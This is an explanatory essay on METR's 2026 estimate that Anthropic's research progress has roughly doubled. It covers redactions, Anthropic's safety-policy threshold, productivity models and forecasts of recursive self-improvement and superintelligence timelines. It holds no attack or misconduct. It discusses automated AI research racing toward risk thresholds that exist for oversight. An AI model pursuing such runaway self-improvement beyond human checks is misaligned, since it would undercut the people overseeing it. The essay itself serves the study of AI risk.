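AI research is the only field where outsiders have tried to measure a current speed-up. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models.

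Researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the latest year brought nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace.

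That interval covers only statistical noise. Other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

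The result is in years, but it still depends on a scale. To estimate when the old trend would have reached the October 2026 scores, METR has to extend that trend past October 2025, and it does so with a straight line. Relabelling every score would not change the result if the old trend were relabelled too. But if progress on the old path would have curved upward or downward in AECI points, the date would change, and so would the number of years. The definition avoids comparing the sizes of steps only when the baseline path is already known.

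Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration, but the public version leaves out the reasons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

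A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the full version. White accepted that this made the work hard to verify. Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that METR read the data correctly, but a company selling AI also has reasons to welcome a finding that its models are improving quickly.

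Anthropic had been more cautious in public in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version of the same document. Anthropic considered its own estimate more likely too high than too low. With an error range as wide as METR's, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2, and the difference matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

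The baselines also differ. METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, when AI already gave programmers some help. Anthropic's policy compares it with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. If AI had already sped up research in METR's baseline period by a tenth, a doubling since then would be a 2.2-fold speed-up over research without AI. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic has already met it.

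### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration. On the AECI figures, that is about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. It thinks other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR calls the 80 percent judgement substantially uncertain, and most of the evidence others would need to check it is redacted.

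Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that running more experiments could have sped up progress without much help from AI. Companies use computing power for experiments as well as training, so METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but became less comfortable with that position.

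Measures of work done give a less direct check. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Even so, every standard economic model Kwa (2026) tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful when machines write it. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

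Doubling a researcher's output does not double progress, a difference that Cotra works through in reverse. She starts from a doubling of overall progress and asks how much faster the researchers must be working:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If the two normally contribute equally and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
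2. Better software needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, she thinks the required increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits well, but people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra's range is wide, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Tadepalli's point also changes the second step, because labour needs to rise only 4.5-fold instead of ninefold if software improves three times as fast and the computing power for experiments has doubled relative to its trend.

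Cotra compares her tenfold figure to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team spends time coordinating and ten people rarely finish a job in a tenth of the time.

### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project built its AI 2027 scenario around a similar quantity, the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much research progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. To forecast a milestone, the group estimates how long human researchers would take to reach it and divides by the multiplier, which rises along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used this method in *Takeoff Forecast* to estimate that superintelligence would arrive about one year after an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, with wide error margins.

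Forecasting with the multiplier doesn't require a scale of intelligence, but it does require an estimate of how long people alone would take to build a superintelligence, and nobody has ever built one. If the multiplier stays constant, an estimate that is off by a factor of five makes the forecast off by the same factor.

The group also uses a second multiplier, which measures pace relative to the scenario rather than to research without AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress running at 65 percent of the scenario's pace and calculated that the scenario's final burst of progress, set in 2027, would instead come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because the scenario itself speeds up, progress at a constant 65 percent of its pace would still accelerate.

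METR's assessment sharply changed the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. In their November update, they estimated that AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold. This is roughly METR's figure of 1.9 after removing the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to causes other than AI. The estimate put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 percent.

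They used the figure to filter their model, keeping only simulated futures in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those, an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary arrived by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, the latest of which came from extrapolating the gains that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves.

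Filtering can't fix a model. If METR's figure is right, the model had given the present a very low probability, and the futures left after filtering are the extreme ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

### Does the acceleration compound?

Cotra's main argument is that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, because better AI speeds up research, faster research improves AI, and each cycle takes less time than the last.

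Two speeds are not enough to determine such a curve. Lifland and colleagues used speeds of 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November. If each ordinary year of progress multiplies the speed by the same factor, the speed becomes infinite about 14 months after November. If each ordinary year instead multiplies the speed above 1 (0.2 in May and 0.7 in November) by the same factor, this happens after about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolated the part above 1 when forecasting how much AI would speed up coding, which was reasonable because a speed of 1 means AI gives no help. But if the true speed in May was 1.4, the same method gives about 15 months instead of six.

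Whether the loop runs away depends on how much progress each further doubling of speed takes. In the table, research starts at twice the ordinary pace, and the next doubling is assumed to take two ordinary years of progress, or 12 calendar months at that pace. For simplicity, the speed stays constant between doublings.

| Progress needed for each further doubling | Months from 2× to 4× | 4× to 8× | 8× to 16× | 16× to 32× | Outcome |
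|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | Infinite after 24 months |
| Rises by half each time | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | Infinite after 48 months |
| Doubles each time | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady exponential |
| Triples each time | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 | Speed doubles ever more slowly |

All four rows agree for the next year, so we could not tell them apart even with a correct measurement of today's speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that improvements in AI software can sustain themselves only if doubling the inputs at least doubles the outputs, over many doublings. In 2025 they thought this was about as likely as not.

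According to Lorica and to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This makes the bottom row less likely in the short run, but it is weaker evidence about later doublings, when experiments may limit progress. In Cotra's equation, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra computing power for experiments speeds up software progress only tenfold.

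Tadepalli's other objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while superintelligence means outperforming the best people at nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues give AI that can do this a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. People who expect it much later often argue that AI will first need data from fields outside AI research, which take time to collect. Faster work on well-specified tasks does not show that they are wrong, because doing years' worth of ordinary research in less time can bring a milestone sooner only if a lack of research was delaying it.
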